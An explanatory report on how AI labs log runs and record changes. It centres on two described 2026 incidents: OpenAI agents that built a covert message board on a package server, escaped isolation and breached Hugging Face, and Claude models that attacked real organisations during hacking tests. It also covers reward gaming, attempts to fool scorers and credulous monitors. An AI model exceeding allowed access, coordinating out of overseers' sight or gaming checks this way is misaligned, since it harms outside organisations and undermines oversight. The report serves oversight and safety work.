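# Documentation and Audit Logging of AI Behaviour in Research Labs

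## What labs record, and why an unrecorded change escapes approval

Documentation and audit logging of AI behaviour means keeping records of what an AI system is, what it does and who changed it. Software writes some of these records automatically while the system runs. People write the rest, such as a note that a colleague changed an instruction, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it. The records form an audit trail if a later reader can use them together to establish who or what changed the system, when, and on whose authority.

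AI research labs depend on records of how their systems behave because the people who make decisions about a system seldom watch it work. A manager or safety committee lets a model run on the company's servers, or confines it to a closed network, after reading a description of the model, the tools it had and its test results. AI systems change often, sometimes unintentionally. If nobody adds a change to the description, the changed system keeps running under permission given for an earlier version.

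### One evaluation, from launch to stored record

An evaluation is a test in which a lab gives a system a task and scores the result. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes one evaluation through all its stages. The team comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart, the evaluation organisation METR and several other groups. The evaluation measures how well a model performs at cybersecurity work, using Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional-level hacking competitions in which the solver must find a hidden string of text.

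A model alone only turns text into more text. To attempt a puzzle, it needs a program called a harness, or scaffold, which carries out its commands and returns the results. The model and harness together make an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that testing an agent tests the harness as well as the model.

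Before launch, staff choose a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at one point in training. They also set up the task, the tools, the network access and the scoring program, which together make up the environment. In the Cybench example, the agent worked in an isolated Linux container and could run commands and Python code. It could use up to 2.5 million tokens, or word fragments, on each attempt, with no limit on actions or time. The scoring program marked each attempt right or wrong and accepted any number of submissions. The instructions described the work as solving cybersecurity tasks but did not mention that it was a test. If someone changed any of these settings before the next evaluation, the two scores would measure different things.

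The agent attempted every puzzle ten times, for a total of 400 runs. A run is one execution, from start to stop, of an agent's task, a whole evaluation or a training job. During a run, software writes a log, a time-ordered record of events. The log of one agent's run is its transcript, which contains the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' replies. A transcript can still mislead readers about the outcome. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent reports that a flight is booked, but the real outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

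At the end the software stores a file. The Cybench team used Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, and UK AISI's *Log Files* lists what such a file holds:

- the task, the model, the time of creation and the generation settings;
- a status, which shows whether the evaluation succeeded or stopped with an error;
- each attempt with its input, output, target answer and score;
- the overall results and the number of tokens that the model used;
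- later edits to the file's labels, with a note of where they came from.

Researchers usually read these records through a documentation console, the screen where staff also enter them. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* describes one that displays message histories, scoring decisions and other details of an evaluation. Dubois and colleagues pooled the logs of several evaluations in a database, which held 1,247 transcripts from four models after they dropped empty and incomplete runs. They note that reading every transcript in a large collection is impractical, so labs also use monitors. A monitor, which their guide calls a "scanner", is a program that reads logs and flags entries for a person to check. Simple monitors search for particular words, while others are AI models that answer a question about each transcript.

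An evaluation log describes one test of one version of a system. To track the system's full history, a lab needs a change register, where staff record each change with its author, reason, approval and test results. Inspect keeps a similar but smaller record for score corrections. When a researcher corrects a score with the editing function, the software keeps the old value and can store the researcher's name and reason with the new one.

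### Unrecorded adaptation and its sources

An unrecorded adaptation is a change in what a system is or does that is missing from the record its overseers rely on. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define an AI system to include its prompts and retrieval databases (collections of documents it can look up) as well as its weights, because these strongly influence what it can do. By that definition, adding a line to a prompt changes what the system is, even if the weights stay the same.

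A system's behaviour varies from run to run. According to Anthropic's guide, an agent with a 75% chance of success on a task will pass three runs in a row only about 42% of the time. One unexpected failure is therefore no evidence of change. To establish a change, researchers need to compare the new behaviour with a baseline, the recorded earlier behaviour, using enough runs of each.

Many changes come from people, who retrain weights, edit prompts, grant permissions and replace infrastructure. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made in 2026 to Claude Code, its programming agent. On 4 March engineers lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers. On 26 March they released code meant to delete the model's older reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. On 16 April they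 tried to shorten the model's replies by adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Users complained that the assistant had become forgetful and less intelligent, though Anthropic found no fault in the layer that runs the model.

Only part of this was unrecorded. The engineers had measured a slight loss from the lower effort setting and explained the new default to users in the product. But a lab can list every edit accurately and still have no record of what an edit did, as happened with the other two changes. The deletion code had a bug that removed reasoning at every later turn of an affected session, so the description of the change did not match the system people were using. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests. The prompt line had caused no visible loss in weeks of internal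 testing, but a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop.

Training produces changes that no one records because no one decided to make them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the models behind ChatGPT acquired a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had been training a "Nerdy" personality by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, was meant to favour playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it was also higher for answers with creature words than for answers to the same problem without them.

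This reward applied only to the Nerdy setting, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the setting. Outputs that contained the habit could then enter later training data, which strengthened it further. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. There had been no collapse in evaluation scores to alert the lab. At best, a change register would have held an accurate but incomplete entry for a playful-style reward.

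A system can also change while it runs, without any change to its weights or prompt, if it reads what earlier runs have left behind. Suppose an agent keeps a notes file and reads it at the start of each task. If one run finds a way round a blocked website and writes it down, later runs start with that knowledge, along with anything else earlier runs recorded. Shared storage can have the same effect across many agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training wrote files into a store of software packages and came to use it as a message board for sharing methods of reaching the internet. An evaluation of any one agent with an empty store would have missed this.

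### Never captured, not read, not reported

Default settings can leave a change unrecorded. To save storage, Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus every call that ends in an error. If the raw traffic changes at the hundredth call without causing an error, the stored file has no raw copy of the change, although the messages remain in the transcript. Changes to shared storage are harder to record, because a file about one run has no obvious place for the contents of a server that thousands of runs can alter.

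In other cases the log contains the evidence, but nobody reads it. In the worked example by Dubois and colleagues, the Cybench scores were unexpectedly low. When the team read a sample of transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or given up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught a few of these refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The example gives no figure for how much the refusals lowered the scores, but someone who read only the scores could have mistaken the agents' unwillingness to hack for a lack of skill. Inspect makes it easy to read only the scores, because its log files can reach several gigabytes and so it lets researchers load just the header with the overall results.

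The same guide mentions AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave the model a clue that it was in a test.

The remaining possibility is that someone reads the evidence but it does not reach the people who decide. One OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in late May 2026, but the leaders responsible for the company's response in July did not know of it. The person who reads the evidence may also have some power to decide. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced an alert of 27 June to the message board and judged that the evaluation could go on. Whether the finding had by then reached the people who decide depends on what the lab had authorised on-call staff to settle.

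One case falls between reading and reporting. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Staff had seen the evidence but had no finding to report. It makes most sense to count this as unread evidence, because reading a log includes recognising what is in it.

The essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* divides the work in much the same way. It asks companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. Because the essay relies on public materials, its claim that internal use goes largely unmonitored rests more on a lack of disclosure than on evidence of what companies do. Separating these steps is useful because failures at each need different remedies. More logging fixes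 a failure to record, but it doesn't help when a finding never leaves the team that made it, and it adds to the logs nobody has read.

### How a missing entry undermines an approval

The argument that connects record-keeping with approval has four steps:

1. People approve a system on the strength of a description of it.
2. The description draws on records of the system's make-up, its environment and its test results.
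3. If the system changes and the records do not, the description becomes false while its wording stays the same.
4. A description that reads as it did before prompts nobody to reassess the system.

After an unrecorded change, the lab has lost its reason for confidence in the system, because the tests and judgements behind the approval concern a version that is no longer in use. The changed system is not necessarily dangerous, and may even be safer than the old one.

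Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that step 3 happens easily with systems under internal deployment, meaning those available only within the company. A product for customers tends to come in versions, and people can test and describe it again at each release, but an internal system needs no releases. Staff may fine-tune it (train it further) on the company's own code, connect it to more tools or combine it with other models in a shared workflow. One assessed system can also split into several variants that develop separately. It may pass from experiment to something the company relies on without any moment that counts as deployment.

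Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it daily, add tools and rearrange the work around it. By March it may have substantially different capabilities, yet the company has no duty to disclose this, because it decides for itself which changes are "material" and has judged each one too small. Kwon and Casper analyse laws and proposed laws, some of which contain broad exemptions for research. They do not measure how quickly any lab's systems change, so their example shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

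A company might reassess its system whenever a change raises the score on a test of hacking skill by five points or more. If twelve successive changes each raise the score by two points, and staff compare each version only with the one before it, no change triggers a reassessment, even though the last version scores 24 points above the first. If they compare each version with the one the company approved, the third change triggers a reassessment. Staff therefore have to use the approved version as the baseline, which requires a record of it.

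Step 4 is the easiest to dispute, since people can learn of a change by other routes. User complaints led Anthropic to the faults in Claude Code, and users also noticed GPT-5.1's odd manner. Kwon and Casper reply, in effect, that internal systems lack this protection because they have no customers to complain and no outside researchers to examine them. That is largely right, though employees are users too, and OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins at once when they began testing GPT-5.5 as a programming agent. But the goblins appeared in answers that people read. An agent that has begun to probe the network may still give an ordinary answer, in which case only its log will show the change.

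### Which changes could alter an earlier decision

Researchers can reasonably object that labs change their systems constantly, that most changes are harmless, and that a form for each would slow the research and make the few important entries hard to find. Anthropic's guide acknowledges that even rigorous evaluation can look like overhead to a team that wants to ship. Kwon and Casper, who discuss requiring auditable records of system modifications, list the compliance burden among the main drawbacks and expect it to grow as oversight becomes more intense. The goblins also seem to support the objection, since OpenAI did not find them especially alarming at first and few people would want a safety committee to spend an afternoon on them.

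The objection is strongest against a rule that people must write up and review everything. Much of the recording can be automatic, though it takes storage. Human judgement is scarcer, so it makes sense to reserve it for changes that might have led the people who approved the system to ask for another test, tighten a restriction or refuse. These might include a new route to the internet, an extra tool, a different scoring program or a monitor that someone has switched off, but not a new colour scheme for a chart. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Kwon and Casper report that it cites additional tools and more computing power at the time of use as events that can require a developer to update its report on a model.

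People must apply the test before they know what a change does. Whoever wrote the deletion code in Claude Code would have called it an efficiency measure, and the line about short replies looked stylistic. Intent is therefore a poor guide. It is safer to sort changes by the part of the system they touch, and Anthropic has moved in that direction. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, whatever its purpose, and promises an observation period and a gradual release for any change that could make the model less capable. Other edits need only a line in the register.

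This test leads to a different conclusion about the goblins than the objection did. They would hardly have changed a decision about whether ChatGPT was safe to release. But the Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, and anyone who had approved its reward expecting the effects to stay within that setting had reason to reconsider once the habit appeared elsewhere. The harmless word was evidence that a reward for one setting could change the model in all of them. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training, and had to add an instruction to its programming agent to restrain the habit.

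## Two 2026 cases in which the logs held the warning

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking skill. Both labs had logs containing evidence of trouble weeks or months before they stopped it. OpenAI staff saw some of that evidence on at least three occasions, but the tests continued. At Anthropic, nobody appears to have read the evidence until the news from OpenAI prompted a search.

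### OpenAI: a package server becomes a message board

The test at OpenAI was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find a weakness in software and write a working attack on it. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the models' full ability, so it relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet. Each run had its own container, but OpenAI let the agents fetch the software packages they needed from an internal server running a product called Artifactory. Many runs shared one login for this server, and agents could write files to it as well as read them.

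The earliest sign of trouble is a file that an agent wrote to the server on 20 April. A table in OpenAI's August technical report on the incident lists it as the first known case of an agent writing an arbitrary file there. The report's narrative starts later, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run left a file on the server while trying to reach the internet. The report does not mention anyone noticing either file at the time. One stray file would not have been alarming, but it showed that agents could use the server for something other than fetching packages.

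On 12 May an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that its environment lacked. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the server asking for it, which was the first message to other agents. The next day other agents came across such notes and started writing their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents did all this with the login OpenAI had given them, so a security tool that looks for break-ins would probably have found nothing wrong. But a person who read the notes could have seen that separate runs were now in contact.

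By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of prohibited internet access and an agent using the board. The technical report does not identify the team, its conclusions or whom it told. Training and testing continued, and OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs for the model most responsible for the breach.

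### The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

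OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The activity may have looked normal, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan networks and attack things. But the test was acceptable only because the agents were isolated from the internet and presumably from one another, and the responders had just found evidence that they were not isolated. Their findings justified asking whoever had approved the test to look at it again.

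The agents kept using the server, and their heavy use made it stop working late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident. They found scripts, configuration changes and an unauthorised user account, which together showed that an intruder had administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI started using a rebuilt server, removed the shared login from new research runs and blocked the weaknesses it had identified.

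This response dealt with a compromised server but not with agents that had learned to cooperate across runs, because the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that this was the problem. OpenAI admits that, at the time, they did not know the message board existed or see the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days before the incident was opened.

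Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within minutes of midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board, this time with messages in folder names instead of files. Many of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model. If so, rebuilding the server reversed the changes to the server but not the change in the model.

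### The breach, and how OpenAI learned of it

The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks. Many of those tasks may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. On 10 July an agent found credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

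OpenAI did not discover this from its own logs while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package server, and staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the intrusion, which linked the two investigations. OpenAI made the incident public the next day.

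The link came nine days after the breach began and 23 days after on-call staff had examined the message board. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

Most of the early part of this timeline has no outside confirmation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour, but their investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the scope of the incident (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Staff saw signs of trouble on three occasions before the breach, all of them before 7 July, so OpenAI is the only source for them. These admissions reflect badly on the company, which makes them easier to believe, but it could have left out others.

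### OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have caught the agents

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It used them mainly on its employees' use of coding agents, and much less on training and evaluation. It has since extended them to both. OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face.

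This is the company's own hindsight test, and the technical report states the result in a single sentence, without describing how OpenAI ran the test or how many false alarms the same monitors raise on ordinary runs. People who test a monitor after an incident also know what it should have looked for. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's older monitoring system, as it stood on and before 21 July. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI was expanding the system during the review, so these findings do not refute the claim about the present version, but they are a reason to want an outside test of it.

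If the claim is true, a page would have reached staff on 9 or 10 July, a little more than a day before the breach. They had already received an alert on 27 June, traced it to the right evaluation and found the message board. Another page would have prevented the breach only if the people who received it had stopped the run, which is why OpenAI has also written new rules for responding to such alerts.

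### Anthropic: three incidents in 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. On the first day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have obtained that access, and they stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day, they had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had accessed a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

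In each case, Claude had to break into a fictional target in a capture-the-flag exercise, the type of hidden-text puzzle found in Cybench. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had a live connection that neither company knew about.

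Claude Opus 4.7 was the model in four of the six runs. It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

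Anthropic does not suggest in its account that the connection had ever been closed, so the description of the environment may have been wrong from the first run, rather than becoming out of date when the system changed. Either way, people had allowed the evaluations to go ahead on the understanding that the agents could not reach anyone else's computers.

The transcripts contained strong hints, in plain English, that the understanding was false. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system it was attacking was real. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution" if this were the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation. Anthropic could not rely on warnings from outside. By 30 July it had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The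 Python registry's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but Anthropic did not learn of the incident until its own review.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had seen the transcripts sooner. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Anthropic also admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When that configuration was wrong, little else could stop the agent or alert a person.

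A sample is a poor way to find something this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had selected 1% of those transcripts at random, it would have had roughly a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have missed all of them more than half the time. Anthropic does not give the size of its sample. A small sample might still have exposed the open connection if many harmless runs had also used it, and the important step was to close that connection.

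### What Anthropic found later

The July review was incomplete. It had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs and moved the earliest case back by about three months.

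Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is some evidence that the method works, though it still depends on Claude recognising an incident.

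Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. It reports that monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this kind of behaviour reliably, but that monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they would have accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. METR had similar trouble at OpenAI. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI models used to analyse the agents' activity were often "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

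Anthropic's researchers had made a similar mistake. In July they described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. They withdrew that explanation in September. When they edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real and let the model continue from there, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They now think that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. The logs reliably recorded what the models did, but the models' statements in them were weaker evidence of why they did it.

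METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees. Two later METR publications about Anthropic are separate from this investigation. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relies solely on the company's own risk report. The second, from November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is not part of the inquiry into hacking incidents. In a separate case, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during testing by UK AISI, whose evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes the analyses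 that AISI and Anthropic published in October.

### Where the record failed in each lab

Failure to read or report the evidence played a larger part in these two cases than failure to capture it. OpenAI could later date the agents' first file to the minute. Some agents tried to alter their outputs and message logs to fool the scoring program, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scoring programs and monitors use.

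No record that OpenAI's leaders relied on stated that the environment now included a channel between runs and a route to the internet. As far as the company's account shows, the reason from 20 April until about 26 May was that nobody had read the evidence. After that, the reason was a failure of reporting. Staff identified the message board on 27 June, so the Indian Express's description of the agents hacking through systems for two months "without anyone realizing" what they were doing is true of the leaders but not of those staff. The people who allowed the evaluations to resume on 7 July had presumably heard that the server was repaired, which was accurate but left out the most important fact.

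At Anthropic, the main failure was that staff did not check the transcripts sooner. The written description of the environment was wrong, but the transcripts contained enough information to correct it. Once staff looked, they stopped the evaluations the same day, found three incidents by the next and notified the affected organisations three days after that. There is no sign that one team had known about a problem in these runs without the information reaching others. Anthropic does report a problem closer to OpenAI's in its training work, where human reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

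Reading more of the logs would probably have made a large difference at Anthropic. All four incidents came from environments built by the same partner, each with a connection open by mistake. If someone had read the January transcript at the time and checked the partner's other environments, the three later incidents might not have happened. At OpenAI, reading more of the logs would have helped in April and May. By the end of June, the company needed a way to pass on what its responders knew to someone who had the authority to stop the run and was willing to use it.

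### What better logging could not have prevented

Logging does not close a network connection or repair a server. The agents at OpenAI used weaknesses in the package server unknown to its developer, which no inventory of known faults would have listed. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Checking the network connection before each evaluation would have been a more direct remedy than reading the logs afterwards.

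Logs are also less useful when an incident unfolds quickly. The agents at Hugging Face went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The malicious Python package did its damage in about an hour. Someone who reviewed those logs the next morning could have limited the consequences and warned the victims, but preventing the intrusion would have required a monitor that could automatically block an action or end a run, or a person on duty who was ready to do so.

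Better logs would not have removed the agents' reasons for looking elsewhere, either. OpenAI had given tasks that no model had ever solved to models trained to persist. It found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Anthropic had told its models to find a flag without telling them which systems were out of bounds. It now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm that each exercise can be solved, and to state in the instructions what the model may and may not access.

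## What to write down about changes and runs

OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed tests to proceed based on a false description of the environment. A lab can catch such a description by comparing two kinds of record. The change register lists what people intended to change and why. A run record contains what was in place during one run (the model, its instructions, its tools and its environment), followed by the transcript and the result. If two run records differ and no entry in the register explains the difference, the lab has found an unrecorded adaptation. If the register has an entry but the run records before and after it are identical, the change never took effect, or took effect on some other system.

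### A tool permission changes between two runs

Suppose a lab tests an agent every week on 50 programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. The agent works in a sealed container, where it reads files with one tool and submits a repair with another. In the 3 March test, the reading tool can open only the files in the task's folder. The agent keeps failing three tasks because it can't see software libraries elsewhere in the container, so on 6 March an engineer edits one line of a settings file to let the tool open any file in the container, and tells no one. The tool can now also open the expected answers that the scoring program uses, because they are stored in the same container. The next test takes place on 10 March.

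These are the two run records, with the question that each field would help a later reader settle. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Later question | 3 March | 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | Which weights produced this behaviour? | Step 42,000 | Step 42,000 |
| Prompt | What had staff told the agent to do? | Version 7 | Version 7 |
| Tools and permissions | What could the agent have done, whether or not it did? | Read files in the task folder; submit a repair | Read any file in the container; submit a repair |
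| Environment version | Which tasks, scoring program and software did the agent meet? | Version 3.1 | Version 3.1, plus edits that nobody had saved as a version |
| Network access as tested | Could the agent reach anything outside? | Test at 09:02 found no connection | Test at 09:01 found no connection |
| Agent identity | Which agent took a given action? | Own login, eval-0303 | Own login, eval-0310 |
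| Timestamps | Was a given change already in force? | 09:05 to 13:40 | 09:04 to 13:10 |
| Reasoning | How did the agent explain each step at the time? | All 500 attempts | All 500 attempts |
| Tool calls and replies | What did the agent do, and what did it see? | 11,200 file reads, none outside the task folder | 12,900 file reads, 1,460 outside it |
| Outcome | Did the agent succeed, fail, refuse or hit an error? | 205 of 500 solved | 290 of 500 solved |

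Logins, times, transcripts and scores normally differ between runs. The permission and the unsaved edits also changed, but nobody announced either change, and the register has no entry about the reading tool for that week. The lab now knows that it tested two different systems, so it cannot attribute the 17-point gain to the model.

The transcripts show that the agent mostly used its new access outside the folder to read libraries, as the engineer intended, but in 90 attempts it opened the file of expected answers. Dropping those attempts would not give a fair score, because the agent might have solved some of them without the answers and may have looked for answers mainly on the harder tasks. The lab has to narrow the permission and run the test again.

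A 17-point jump would probably have led someone to investigate anyway. But if the agent had never opened the answers, both runs might have scored about 41%, and only comparing the records would have shown that the next model to take the test could read the answer key.

### The register entry the engineer should have written

| Field | Later question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Which part of the system should we examine? | File-reading tool in the weekly programming test |
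| Old and new version | What exactly is different? | Old: task folder only. New: any file in the container |
| Author | Whom can we ask? | The engineer's name |
| Reason | Does the lab still need the change? | Tasks 12, 31 and 44 fail because the agent cannot read system libraries |
| Expected effect | Did the change do what its author predicted? | Higher scores on those three tasks, no difference elsewhere |
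| Approval | Who accepted the risk, and for which uses? | Head of evaluations, for this test only |
| Tests rerun | What evidence covers the new version? | All 50 tasks, ten attempts each |
| How to reverse it | How do we get back, and what else must we undo? | Restore the old line; discard scores obtained since 6 March |

Writing down the new version might have prevented the problem, because a reviewer who reads "any file in the container" will probably ask what else is in there. Recording the expected effect gives a second chance to notice the problem. Three tasks account for 30 of the 500 attempts, so if the change had worked as predicted, the score could have risen by at most six points, but it rose by 17. A prediction is useful only if a result could contradict it, but people tend to write something vague in this field, such as "improves reliability".

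The last field is easy to fill in for a settings file but much harder for a change made to a model by training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, during training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Because Anthropic had kept a checkpoint from before the model learned this behaviour, it was able to discard three days of training and resume from that checkpoint after altering the environments. The entry for any change to training should therefore name the last checkpoint before the change.

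### Recording what happened as well as what staff intended

Several fields in a run record, most clearly network access, are easy to copy from the plan for the run, but copying them defeats their purpose. In Anthropic's incidents, the plan specified no internet access, and a record copied from it would have repeated the mistake. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the container and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second container. A useful entry records the result of such a check and when it was done.

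Model settings can mislead in the same way. In a case study of 6,390 transcripts from nine models, UK AISI set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, with a budget of 4,096 tokens per message. Two of the models, both from the same developer, barely used it. Someone who saw only the setting would wrongly conclude that these two models had reasoned at length, so the record should also include the number of reasoning tokens used.

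The record of each outcome needs a value for refusals, separate from right and wrong. One of the nine models failed to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and it called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times over 710 attempts, often to submit an apology. Inspect shows a running count of refusals during an evaluation, but according to UK AISI it logs them as warnings only if staff turn that option on.

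The model name that a program requests can differ from the name of the model that replies. The conventions published by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records software produces about its own operation, have a separate field for each. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* gives "gpt-4" as an example of the requested name and "gpt-4-0613", a dated version, as an example of the name in the reply. A lab that stores only the requested name may be unable to tell later whether a provider had moved that name to newer weights. Inspect also records when another model has replaced the one that staff chose.

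Records outside the transcript also have to identify the agent. A package server's log may show only the login an agent used, so an identifier in the lab's own log does not help an investigator who is reading the server's log. OpenAI's agents shared one login for such a server, which made it harder to attribute an action to a particular run. A separate login for each run lets an investigator match the server's log to the lab's.

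### What software can collect automatically

Software can fill in most of a run record at launch, since it has to load the settings anyway. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference for Inspect's log format, lists fields for the model and its settings, the task version, the container type and configuration file, the time and token limits, and the policy for approving the agent's tool calls. If the team keeps its code in git, a system that stores successive versions of files, the log also identifies the saved version in use and shows whether the folder contained edits not yet saved to git. In the example above, the log would have shown that there were unsaved edits, but not what the engineer had changed.

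The log also lists the versions of the software packages in use, because even an upgrade that improves the software can change a score while the model stays the same. UK AISI's *Changelog* includes three Inspect releases from October 2026 that could have this effect. The release of 6 October fixed two scoring programs that had awarded full marks whenever the expected answer reduced to an empty string. The release of 9 October corrected the order of text and images in some prompts, and came with a warning that baselines might shift. The release of 14 October stopped containers, by default, from writing to folders on the machine that hosts them, so a lab that upgraded between two runs would have narrowed its agents' permissions without changing its own files.

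Inspect also logs changes that staff make during a run. If someone uses its control command to raise a time limit, for example, the log records the new value, the author of the change, the time and, where the software can determine it, the previous value. The entry also shows whether the change affected only one task or every task in the same process. The format requires an author but not a reason. Inspect logs only changes made through Inspect itself, so a change to the permissions of a separate server would not appear in the evaluation log.

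Staff need to be able to compare the records of two runs side by side. Inspect can export a run's complete configuration as a short text file, which a colleague can use to repeat the run. Comparing two of these files shows which settings differ. For more systematic comparisons, UK AISI refers users to Inspect's programming interface.

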